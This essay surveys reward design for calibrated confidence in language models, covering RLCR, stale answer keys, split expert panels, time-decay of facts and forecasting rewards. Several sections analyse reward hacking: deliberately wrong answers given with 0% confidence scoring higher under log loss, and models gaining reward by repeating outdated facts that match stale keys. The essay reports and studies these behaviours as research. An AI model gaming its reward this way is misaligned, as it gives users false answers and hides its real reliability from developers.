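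RLCR's reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Users may have different thresholds, each accepting an answer only if the stated confidence reaches their own. Wu and colleagues rescaled the rule so that every reward lies between −1 and 1, then averaged it over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gave exactly RLCR's formula. A model trained this way doesn't need to know the user's threshold, since the user can apply it afterwards.

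This version worked better in their tests. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on mathematics, then tested it on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Its calibration error was about as low as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, even though it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model's calibration seems partly separate from its factual knowledge and able to carry over between subjects.

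*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a scoring rule that, without rescaling, gives a right answer its stated confidence c and a wrong answer c + ln(1 − c). The score for a wrong answer falls without limit as c approaches 1, so a single mistake made with near certainty can outweigh many right answers.

### Why log loss can reward deliberate mistakes

Log loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. It scores an answer given with confidence q as ln(q) if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, where ln is the natural logarithm. But adding log loss to a correctness reward can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt.

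Suppose a model's best guess at a birthday has a 50% chance of being right. If it gives that guess with 50% confidence, its expected score is 0.5 for correctness plus ln(0.5), or −0.69, for confidence, which totals −0.19. If it instead answers "35 March" with 0% confidence, it scores 0, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence is perfectly accurate. The deliberate mistake scores higher whenever the honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Under RLCR, the expected score is 0.25 for the honest guess and 0 for the impossible date.

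Damani and colleagues give the general condition that, at any stated confidence, a right answer must score at least as high as a wrong one after adding the bonus for correctness and subtracting the confidence penalty. With the Brier score, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by at most 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. With log loss, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 0%, so no fixed bonus is enough.

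Damani and colleagues saw no clear case of this trick in their own training runs. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, did find it on practical datasets and call it confidence reward hacking. Their analysis also shows that the Brier score has the same flaw when it is used without the correctness bonus or given more weight than the bonus.

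Tan and colleagues also found that rewards can be safe from this trick and still push models towards overconfidence or underconfidence. A model that can't estimate its chances of being right perfectly will tend to err in whichever direction is penalized less. RLCR's reward penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points as much as understating it by 20. The average without rescaling penalizes overstatement more, so models trained on it tend to understate their confidence. A developer might want that in medicine, where false confidence can do more harm than excessive doubt.

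### The experiment on Qwen2.5-7B

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs. Both relevant paragraphs were included in a third of the questions, one was missing from another third, and both were missing from the rest, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six datasets it had not been trained on, which covered general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics.

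The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

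On HotpotQA, RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63% of the time, with an average gap of 37 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Always claiming 100% confidence would produce the same gap, so the figures are consistent with a model that claimed to be almost certain of everything. Its calibration on HotpotQA was still better than the base model's because its answers had improved. On unfamiliar questions, its answers hardly improved and its calibration got worse.

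The comparison is slightly unfair to the correctness-only model, which was never trained to state its confidence. The researchers asked it for a number after it had answered. But when they had it analyse its uncertainty first, as the RLCR model did, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an error of just 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward.

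The second model in the table, a classifier trained to predict whether answers are right, came close to RLCR on both measures of calibration. This approach requires running two models instead of one, but it shows that a developer can get calibrated estimates without changing the reward for the answers. Training on mathematics gave similar results, with an ECE of 0.39 for the base model, 0.26 with the correctness-only reward and 0.10 with RLCR.

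An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question. Training may cause part of the difficulty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from the confidence values it produces. If it writes 95% in every attempt, training cannot reward it for writing 60%.

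### When the reference is out of date

The proof concerns the probability that an answer matches the reference, which is also the probability that the answer is true if the reference is right. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume the reference is right and require questions to have a "deterministic and well-defined set of correct answers". When the reference is wrong, the same theorem guarantees that the model will be rewarded for predicting the reference's error.

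Suppose 30% of the answer keys in a training set are stale, and the model knows the current answer to every question but can't tell which keys are old. If it always gives the current answer, it matches the key 70% of the time. Under the formula, it maximizes its expected reward by stating 70% confidence, which earns 0.7² = 0.49. Stating 100%, which would be accurate, earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. Training would teach the model to say it is 70% sure even though its answers are always right. A calibration test against the same keys would show an error of 0, so the developer wouldn't notice the real gap of 30 points.

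Now suppose the model can tell which keys are stale. This is plausible if old questions come from one dataset with a recognisable style. For a stale question about same-sex marriage, the key is 35 countries, but the current number is 38. Answering 38 earns −1 with full confidence and 0 with 0% confidence. Answering 35 with full confidence earns 1, the highest possible reward. If the model gives the outdated answer for every stale key and the current answer elsewhere, always with full confidence, its average reward is 1, compared with 0.49 for the model that couldn't tell. A model therefore gains more by repeating outdated facts when it can predict its grader more accurately.

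Stale answer keys cause a different problem when abstention is rewarded. If 30% of keys are stale and the model can't tell which, a threshold of 0.75 gives even a correct answer an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model would do best to say "I don't know" to questions whose answers it knows. With *TruthRL*'s threshold of 0.5, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the model should keep answering.

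The 70% figure could be useful, but only by luck. Stale keys cluster in certain subjects, such as populations, officeholders and prices, so a model may learn to be less sure about those subjects than about birthplaces. That could help a user who asks about a population two years later, when the model's own knowledge has aged. But the figure reflects how many keys went out of date before training, which need not match how much the world changes afterwards.

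Damani and colleagues found that verifier errors could destabilise training on mathematics, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. HotpotQA can't be filtered this way. They required the model's answer to match the key word for word, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong. Some of the doubt that the model learned to express may have been about whether its wording would match the key.

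### When a panel is split

The same problem arises when experts disagree. Suppose a developer asks 100 specialists whether intermittent fasting benefits people with diabetes, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. The developer has to turn these answers into a single label for the reward, and what the model learns depends on how they do it.

If each training example takes its label from one specialist picked at random, "yes" matches the label 60% of the time. The model does best by answering "yes" with 60% confidence, for an expected reward of 0.36. Answering "yes" with certainty would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and answering "no" with 40% confidence would earn 0.16. Here the stated confidence is informative to the user because it equals the share of specialists who agree with the answer.

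If the majority sets the label, the label is always "yes", and the model does best by stating 100%, which earns a reward of 1. Stating 60% earns 0.84, so training pushes the model away from the share of the panel that said yes. With small panels, the best confidence to state falls between 60% and 100%. If 60% of a large profession would say yes, a majority of five randomly chosen members will say yes about 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85% of the time. The model's confidence therefore changes with the labelling procedure, even though the evidence on fasting is the same in every case.

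None of these schemes gives a positive reward for the most informative answer, that specialists are split 60 to 40. This answer matches neither "yes" nor "no", so a strict verifier marks it wrong, and the model can score at most 0, by stating 0% confidence. If the verifier treats the answer as an abstention, *TruthRL* also gives it 0. A model that can describe the split exactly would therefore score no higher than one that knows nothing about fasting.

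Kalai and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They call the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a false trichotomy, because a speaker can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. They defend the simplification as practical, since it at least gives models a way to admit ignorance. That defence is fair for questions about birthdays, but "I don't know" is the wrong admission for questions about fasting, where the uncertainty isn't only a gap in the model's knowledge.

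### Whether one number can express both kinds of doubt

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much information a model has. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training data will support a better forecast than 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of ambiguous questions, which even a perfect model couldn't resolve.

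*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts conflicting labels from annotators as aleatoric, which would cover the split panel. But disputed science doesn't fit the category well. Fasting either benefits a given group of patients or it doesn't, and a large trial might settle the matter. Medical research can reduce the doubt, but a language model can't do so by learning more of what people have already written. For a factuality reward, it is more useful to ask whether others know what the model doesn't or whether nobody knows it yet.

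Damani and colleagues mention in a footnote that their theorem makes no distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. RLCR's reward depends only on the chance that the model's answer matches the label, and very different states of knowledge can produce the same chance. Suppose a model thinks a question is equally likely to be settled in favour of "yes" or to be open, with experts evenly split. If a random expert sets the label, the chance that "yes" matches is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Another model may know for certain that experts are split 75 to 25 in favour of "yes". Both models should state 75% confidence, and both are perfectly calibrated.

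The difference matters to the person reading the answer, because looking the question up will probably settle it if the model's memory is at fault, but will only turn up the disagreement if the experts disagree. A patient may then need to ask a doctor which studies apply to them. Similarly, a model may know that the ministry puts the Norland welfare figure at 900 crowns and the university puts it at 400. If it has to choose one and say how likely it is to match the answer key, it might say 50%, which makes it look ignorant of a figure it knows. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes the general situation, in which a model knows the answer and still has several valid responses to choose from.

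Words can separate the two kinds of doubt more easily than a number can. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) argues that the right wording depends on where the doubt comes from. If a question has several good answers, such as which station in Alabama carries a radio show, the model can say there are probably several and name one. If it can't recall when an airline first served a meal, it can say "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1908."

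The RLCR model does write something like this. Before stating its confidence, it analyzes what might be wrong, and its instructions for the HotpotQA runs mentioned ambiguity in the question as a possible source of doubt. The analysis could in principle explain that specialists disagree about fasting. But the reward depends only on the answer, the stated confidence, and whether the analysis is present and in the right place. A model that wrote "I may be misremembering" about a real scientific dispute would get the same reward if its answer and confidence were the same.

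A supporter of calibrated rewards could reply that a single confidence number is enough if it is attached to the right claim, such as that specialists are divided. The Brier score would work as well for that claim as for any other, but only if the reference answer records the division and the verifier accepts a description of it as correct.

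## The case for scoring a claim by its date

When a fact can change, a model should attach its confidence to a dated claim, such as "Same-sex marriage was legal in 35 countries in early 2024", which stays true even if the number later rises. Supporters of date-based scoring therefore want the verifier to treat such a fact as true over an interval. If an answer gives a date, the verifier checks whether the claim was true then. Otherwise, it checks whether the claim was true on the day of the question, since a reader will assume the answer refers to that day.

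An old reference is still useful under this rule. A page from early 2024 is the right evidence for a claim dated to that time, even though it is a poor check on the same claim without a date. The rule also lets a model with old knowledge write something true and useful instead of a wrong answer or "I don't know".

### A denial after the training cutoff

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The version *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its training data contained nothing about the event.

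The cutoff explains only part of the failure. ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on 5 January by searching the web, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the article attributes the failure to the automatic decision about when to search. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, adds that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

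"Maduro was president as of September 2024" would have been true and would have shown the reader how old the information was. Instead, ChatGPT made a claim about January 2026 from evidence that ended 16 months earlier.

Adding a date is not enough, though. The search-based chatbot Perplexity wrote that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", which was accurate, but it also denied the invasion and suggested the user had seen misinformation. A verifier that gave the whole answer credit for its date would reward the denial too. A verifier that checked each claim separately would pass the dated statement and fail the undated denial.

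### What each set of questions added

Researchers have been building sets of time-sensitive questions for several years. TimeQA, from 2021, has about 20,000 questions on 5,500 changing facts and puts the date in the question. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain that its easy questions tend to name a specific time, while its hard ones use looser phrases such as "early 1980s". Some questions have no answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, it named Pierre Fabre when it should have said there was no answer.

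SituatedQA, also from 2021, starts with ordinary undated questions and adds a short timeline of answers to each, which makes it possible to measure how a model's performance changes as the correct answers change. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) tested a model trained on answers from 2018. It got 36.0% of questions right when scored against the 2018 answers but only 17.4% against the 2021 answers, because 48% of the answers had changed. Its expected calibration error doubled from 0.13 to 0.26.

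The model had not changed in those three years, but its calibration had worsened as its facts went out of date. When Zhang and Choi set its confidence to zero on every question whose answer had changed, its calibration error fell to 0.12, so nearly all the extra miscalibration came from outdated answers. In practice, nobody has a complete list of outdated answers, so Zhang and Choi trained a second model to predict how long each fact would last and lowered the confidence of answers that were probably outdated. This reduced the calibration error of two question-answering systems by 50–60%.

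TempLAMA uses about 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements to test how well a language model stores facts tied to particular dates. StreamingQA and RealTimeQA draw on news, so developers can use them to test whether a system keeps up with events. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) say in *How often do Answers Change?* that RealTimeQA and FreshQA periodically refresh their answers. FreshQA also separates facts that change quickly from facts that change slowly. Of its 600 questions, 453 have a true premise and the rest have a false one.

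A model with a 2024 training cutoff can't distinguish a question about Maduro's capture from a question about something that never happened. A reward for rejecting false premises could therefore train the model to deny recent news, unless the verifier also penalises it for denying events after its cutoff.

### Predicting how long an answer will last

A model can't date its claims sensibly unless it can tell which ones expire. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages. Linguists labelled real questions from chatbot users as "evergreen" if the answer would stay the same and "mutable" if it would change. Most were mutable, so the team generated 1,449 evergreen questions to balance the set. A training set that excludes changing facts may therefore leave out much of what people ask.

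The team asked 12 language models to make the same judgement and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect labels. Random guessing scored 0.637, GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, and Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the 12, scored 0.875. A much smaller classifier that the team trained for the task scored 0.906, so making this judgement doesn't seem to require a large model.

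They also used the probabilities that each model assigned to its own words to check whether it was less confident in mutable answers. The correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.35, so a model's confidence is a poor guide to which facts have expired. A model may be very confident in an outdated answer because that answer appeared thousands of times in its training data.

A share price and the name of a monarch are both "mutable", but the share price usually changes much sooner. Piryani and colleagues therefore built RecencyQA, which sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change: within an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year or a few years, after many years, or never. A question about the name of the US president belongs in "a few years", and one about the chemical symbol for gold belongs in "never".

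RecencyQA gives each question a second label because some facts don't change at a steady pace. A question is stationary if it stays in the same class whenever someone asks it. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is non-stationary, since the answer can change within hours during the Games and not at all between them. The dataset has 2,910 stationary questions and 1,121 non-stationary ones, and each comes with a sentence or two of context.

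The labels come from language models. Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became the label. Thirteen votes among 12 classes guarantee only that some class gets at least two votes, not the strict majority that Piryani and colleagues claim. The team marked a question non-stationary whenever the 13 votes were not unanimous, even if three other models had judged it stationary. Some questions may therefore be marked non-stationary only because they were hard for Llama to classify. In a check of 240 questions, the majority view of human annotators matched the class label for 76% and the stationarity label for 78%.

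Given a few examples but no context, Gemma 3 27B, the best of six open models, chose the right class for 52% of questions and came within one class for 79%. The hardest test gave it the same non-stationary question in two contexts that called for different classes. It was right 47% of the time in the first context and 45% in the second, but right in both only 14.8% of the time, compared with the roughly 21% expected if the two results were independent. It may have been giving the same class regardless of context. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

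### Turning a lifespan into a reward

Suppose the governorship of Norland's central bank changes hands every five years on average, and the model's latest evidence, which names a governor called Vega, is 18 months old. If a change is equally likely in every month, the chance that Vega stays through any given month is 59/60, and the chance of staying through all 18 is (59/60)¹⁸, or about 0.74. The general formula is:

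chance that the fact still holds = exp(−age of evidence / average duration) = exp(−1.5/5) = exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.74

A developer could build this into a reward that gives 1 point for a true claim, −1 for a false one and 0 for an abstention, judging each claim at the date to which it applies. A true claim about the past also needs a discount, or the model could answer "Who is the governor?" by naming the governor of 1990 and get full marks. The simplest discount multiplies the claim's point by the chance that the fact still holds. The table compares four answers to the governor question, assuming that a search finds the current governor 95% of the time, returns a wrong name otherwise, and lowers the score by 0.05 points.

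| Answer | Date at which the verifier checks it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Vega is the governor" | Today | 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 |
| "As of 18 months ago, Vega was the governor" | 18 months ago | 1 × 0.74 = 0.74 |
| The model searches and names the governor it finds | Today | 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| "I don't know" | None | 0 |

Searching is best here as long as the penalty for it is less than 0.16 points. Without a search engine, the dated answer is best. Once the evidence is about three and a half years old, the chance that Vega is still governor falls below one half, so the undated answer no longer scores better than abstaining, while the dated answer would still earn about half a point.

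A calibrated model could instead say with 74% confidence that Vega is the governor. Damani and colleagues' reward would give this answer 0.74², or about 0.55. But readers can't tell from the confidence figure alone that the doubt comes from old evidence or that a quick search would remove it.

A composer's birthplace never changes, so its average duration is infinite and no discount applies. A confident undated answer earns the full point, and a search subtracts 0.05 for no gain. The same rule can therefore teach a model to look up governors but not birthplaces. But it doesn't penalise needless dates, so a model might write "As of 2025, Mozart was born in Salzburg" unless another part of the reward discourages it.

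The method is sensitive to errors in the average duration. If the developer's classifier puts the governorship one class too low, at one year instead of a few, the chance falls from 0.74 to exp(−1.5), or 0.22. An error of one class counted as nearly right on RecencyQA, but here it would make a good dated answer worth little.

The model also has to determine the age of its evidence. A training cutoff gives only the latest possible date, and a fact may come from a page written years earlier. The model can also get today's date wrong. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an early test in which Google's model, trained on data through 2024 and disconnected from the internet, accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year. It accepted the date after it got access to live information. A search tool doesn't fully solve this, because the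 model must also detect that enough time has passed to need it. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) cites work in which models that act over time misjudged when to search again.

### Chronofy's version of decay

Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, use exponential decay in a system that retrieves documents for a language model. The validity of each piece of evidence is:

validity = source reliability × exp(−β × age)

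Here β is a rate of decay that depends on the kind of fact. In the paper's tests on hospital records, the best rate for diagnoses was zero, and laboratory results needed the fastest decay. The paper derives the rate for quantities that fluctuate around an average, such as a patient's potassium level. A reading loses information twice as fast as the level drifts back to its average. The argument about the governor involves no such drift, but it also leads to an exponential curve.

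When an answer depends on several facts, Chronofy caps confidence in the answer at the validity of the weakest fact. If that validity is below a threshold, the system requests new data instead of guessing, as a doctor would order another blood test rather than rely on one from six months ago. The cap can still be too high. If an answer requires two independent facts, each with a 0.74 chance of still being true, the cap is 0.74, but the chance that both are true is 0.55.

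Syed and colleagues used the validity score to select and check evidence, not to train a model, and their results suggest caution about using it as a reward. On 897 questions about news, it scored 0.479 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own confidence scored 0.556. The validity score flagged 84 of the 341 confidently wrong answers, or 25%, but it flagged 29% of all answers, so flagging the same share at random would have caught more of these errors. The researchers point out that every passage in this test had already been selected as relevant, so the passages varied little in validity.

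Decay did help with choosing evidence if the system measured age from the right date. Accuracy fell from 45.0% to 38.1% when the system favoured the newest passages, but rose to 48.8% when it favoured passages close to the date in question, which the researchers supplied. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) gives evidence from within the period in question an age of zero and applies decay only outside that period. In a test of memory systems, *When Old Facts Return* (2026) found that sorting purely by recency nearly eliminated outdated answers, but the system attempted only 72 of 130 questions, probably because newer statements on other subjects crowded out the relevant ones. A reward should likewise measure age from today for "Who is the governor?" and from 2019 for "Who was the governor in 2019?"

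### Where a constant rate fails

The exponential formula gives a governor in the first month the same chance of leaving as one in the sixtieth, which is wrong for any post with a fixed term. Evidence of who is US president is almost certainly still correct after 18 months if it dates from just after an inauguration, but if it dates from late in a term, a new president may have taken office since. Zhang and Choi made a similar simplification by ignoring when a fact began. If a post lasts five years and its holder had already served four at the training cutoff, the model's knowledge will probably stay correct for only one more year, not five.

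Averages also hide differences in how fast facts change. Suppose half of Norland's public posts change hands every year on average and the other half every nine years. The average across posts is five years, which would imply that 74% have the same holder after 18 months, but only about 53% will. A developer who applied the five-year average to every post would reward too much confidence in claims about the fast-changing posts and too little in claims about the slow-changing ones.

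The formula also fails for non-stationary facts, because their rate of change depends on events. When newspapers report that the governor is about to resign, the monthly risk of a change jumps from one in 60 to near certainty. A model can respond to this only if it reads the news and revises its estimate, a skill Gemma lacked in the two-context test.

A better curve, such as one that drops on election days, could address these problems. But no curve can help with a fact that experts have revised. The decay formula would assign high validity to the old claim that Gerhard Fischer invented the metal detector, because who invented something doesn't change over time.

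### Existing rewards for temporal questions

Several teams already use reinforcement learning to train models on questions about time. They usually check answers against a temporal knowledge graph, a database in which each fact has a subject, a relation, an object and a date. *TKG-Thinker* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Which team did Luka Dončić play for on 2025-02-03?" A matching database entry lists the Los Angeles Lakers.

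The model in *TKG-Thinker* can search for facts at, before, after or between given dates. A correct final answer earns 1 point, minus a penalty if the format is wrong. A wrong answer can still earn partial credit for good formatting and for retrieving evidence that contained the right answer. The model beat the best earlier system by 7.6 percentage points on MultiTQ, a standard set of questions about dated facts, and by 29.7 points on the questions with several constraints.

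Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Temp-R1*, use a simpler reward of 1 if the answer equals the key and 0 otherwise. They found that training on all the questions at once encouraged the model to run one search and answer immediately, which was enough for the easy questions, so they started with the hard ones. Without this ordering, accuracy on questions with several constraints fell from 55.0% to 14.3%.

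Both rewards check only whether the model's answer matches the database's fixed answer for the date given in the question. They don't score whether that answer is still current. The answer key stays valid because Dončić's team on 3 February 2025 will never change. The model also learns to follow words such as "before" and "last", which it needs to find the right entry. But a user is more likely to ask, "Which team does Dončić play for?" Neither reward teaches a model to notice that its answer may be out of date, to say what date it applies to, or to check whether the database is current.

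Zhou and colleagues did reward abstention, using TimeQA's unanswerable questions. Correctly writing "No Answer" earned 1 point. A right answer earned up to 2 points, 1 for an exact match and up to 1 for overlapping words. A wrong response earned 0 unless some of its words overlapped with the correct answer, and formatting earned a separate bonus. When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model rarely abstained. When the researchers raised the share to 50%, it abstained on every question.

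The scoring helps to explain both results. Suppose the model can't tell which questions are unanswerable and gets no credit for partial overlap. When 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable, always answering scores higher than always abstaining if the model gets just 7% of the answerable questions right. When 50% are unanswerable, it has to get half of the answerable ones right, and the small model matched the answer key on only 43% of the easy test questions even after successful training. A developer who wants a model to abstain selectively therefore has to set the points and the mix of questions together.

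Reinforcement learning on TimeQA's easy questions also nearly eliminated the model's abstention on SQuAD, a reading test that doesn't focus on time. Before training, the model correctly abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions and wrongly refused 1,047 answerable ones. After training, it correctly abstained on 11 and wrongly refused 4.

### Waiting for the outcome

If an event is still unfolding, no reference can contain its result. A developer can ask the model for a probability and assign the reward once the result is known.

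*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models every day on predictions about events that haven't finished yet. At 20:00, the system takes 500 questions about events due to finish the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The system stores the whole attempt and looks up the outcome at 20:30 the next evening. It then calculates the reward as minus the Brier score, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and updates the model. Over eight days of training, three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

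On average, the system discarded 36% of the questions because it could not retrieve their outcomes on time. Some websites were late, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. If postponed and cancelled events drop out, the model trains mostly on events that went ahead on schedule and gets little practice at predicting delays.

Waiting even a day for an outcome is slow for training, and many events take months. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the delay by using past events that happened after the model's training data ends. The team generated about 52,000 training questions from 248,000 news articles published up to April 2025. An example question, based on a later article, asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model sees only articles published at least a month before the answer became known.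 These come from fixed monthly snapshots of the news, because search engines can leak later information through updated pages and rankings. When the team left hints about the answer in the training questions, the model got worse at forecasting.

One study combined a point for accuracy with the calibrated reward from Damani and colleagues. Accuracy alone harmed calibration, and the calibrated reward alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions, probably because it gave the model almost nothing for a good guess. If the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, an honest forecast has an expected calibrated reward of only 0.05², or 0.0025. Adding a point for accuracy raises the expected reward to 0.0525.

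In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B in a similar way on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. On 293 test questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. Before training, the model had scored barely better than it would have by always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the training data, but the test questions came from an independent source.

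*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to scoring a claim by its date. It has a model forecast the same event on several dates, each time with only the news available by then, and scores every forecast against the eventual outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On a test set of later events, the model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score, which here adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on several dates worked better than training on one.

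A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) warns that a lucky guess can earn a reward while a well-supported forecast earns a penalty. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that Norland's parliament will pass a bill, and one attempt states 70% while another states 95%. The 95% forecast scores better if the bill passes, which happens seven times in ten. The 70% forecast scores better on average, with an expected Brier score of 0.21 against 0.27, because the 95% forecast is penalized so heavily when the bill fails.

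A common training method subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the spread of the scores. When the group has only two attempts, the division turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, whatever the margin. The overconfident forecast would then gain seven times in ten and lose three times in ten, so training would favour it. Ye and colleagues prove that dividing by the spread can distort the probabilities a model learns to state, and they leave that step out.

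A delayed reward also needs an outcome that settles the question. Parliament will vote on the bill by a known date, but there is no date by which we will know whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. A developer who waited for the results of one trial would be scoring a forecast of that trial rather than a summary of the evidence.

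## The case for rewarding an accurate report of disagreement

Researchers may not yet have settled whether intermittent fasting benefits people with diabetes, but a verifier can already check which studies exist, what they found and who advises against the diet. Supporters of this approach want to reward answers that accurately report who says what and how strong the evidence is on each side.

Cattan and colleagues reproduce three passages on fasting, two that favour it for people with diabetes and one that advises against it. A good answer might be, "A few small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs, but some guidance advises people with diabetes not to fast." If the answer key is "yes" or "no", neither a correctness-only reward nor a calibrated one can give this answer more than 0. Yet the answer, like a claim that includes its date, stays true even if a later trial shows that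 one side was wrong.

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* reports that as many as 25% of unambiguous questions can lead to conflicting pages on Google Search.

### Matching the answer to the kind of conflict

Web pages can conflict for reasons other than a dispute, so Cattan and colleagues define a different expected behaviour for each type of conflict. They used a language model to judge whether answers followed the expected behaviour, and its verdicts matched human judgements 89% of the time on 100 examples. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, a Google model from 2025, answered as expected.

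| How the sources relate | What the answer should do | Plain prompt | Model classifies the conflict first | Researchers supply the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible partial answers | Combine them, without presenting a debate | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Report the debate and summarise the views neutrally | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
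| Outdated or false information | Give the current or correct answer | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

With a plain prompt, the model handled barely a third of the disputed questions as expected. In the failures the researchers read, it gave only one view or heavily favoured one. Yet across the whole dataset, the search results supported about 96% of its factual sentences, so a reward based only on support would have corrected almost nothing. This is the best evidence that reporting a dispute needs its own reward.

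The rise to 87.9% suggests that the model could already write such answers once it knew there was a dispute. Recognising a dispute was harder, as the best of five models chose the right type of conflict for 65.3% of questions. Looking for conflict also slightly reduced the share of good answers on questions where the sources agreed, and the usual fault in those cases was needless hedging.

### Labelling each claim against each document

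ConflictScore, the measure that Liu and colleagues propose, splits an answer into atomic claims as FActScore does, but it compares every claim with every document separately and labels the document "support", "contradict" or "irrelevant". For each claim it then calculates:

ratio = contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

The measure gives the whole answer two scores, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side. The second is the average ratio over all claims.

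Suppose a search returns the three passages on fasting and a fourth, invented for this example, that also reports benefits. Three documents then support the claim "Fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes" and one contradicts it. The claim counts as conflicted, with a ratio of 1/4, or 0.25. A check that accepts any supporting page would give the claim the full score.

Language models apply these labels fairly well. Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims from existing datasets, 1,280 of them with conflicting documents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method correctly told conflicted claims from unconflicted ones 93.5% of the time. It was weakest on unconflicted claims about controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and wrongly labelled 13 of those 79 claims (about one in six) as conflicted. A reward with that error rate would sometimes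 encourage a model to report a dispute that its sources don't contain.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether instructions alone could make models acknowledge conflict. Three models wrote short reports on 100 controversial topics from documents that disagreed. A brief instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's share of conflicted claims from 51.3% to 50.4%, and detailed rules lowered it to 50.2%. The detailed rules raised Qwen3-32B's share from 53.9% to 55.8%. They conclude that prompts have limited effect and that models may need training that takes conflict into account.

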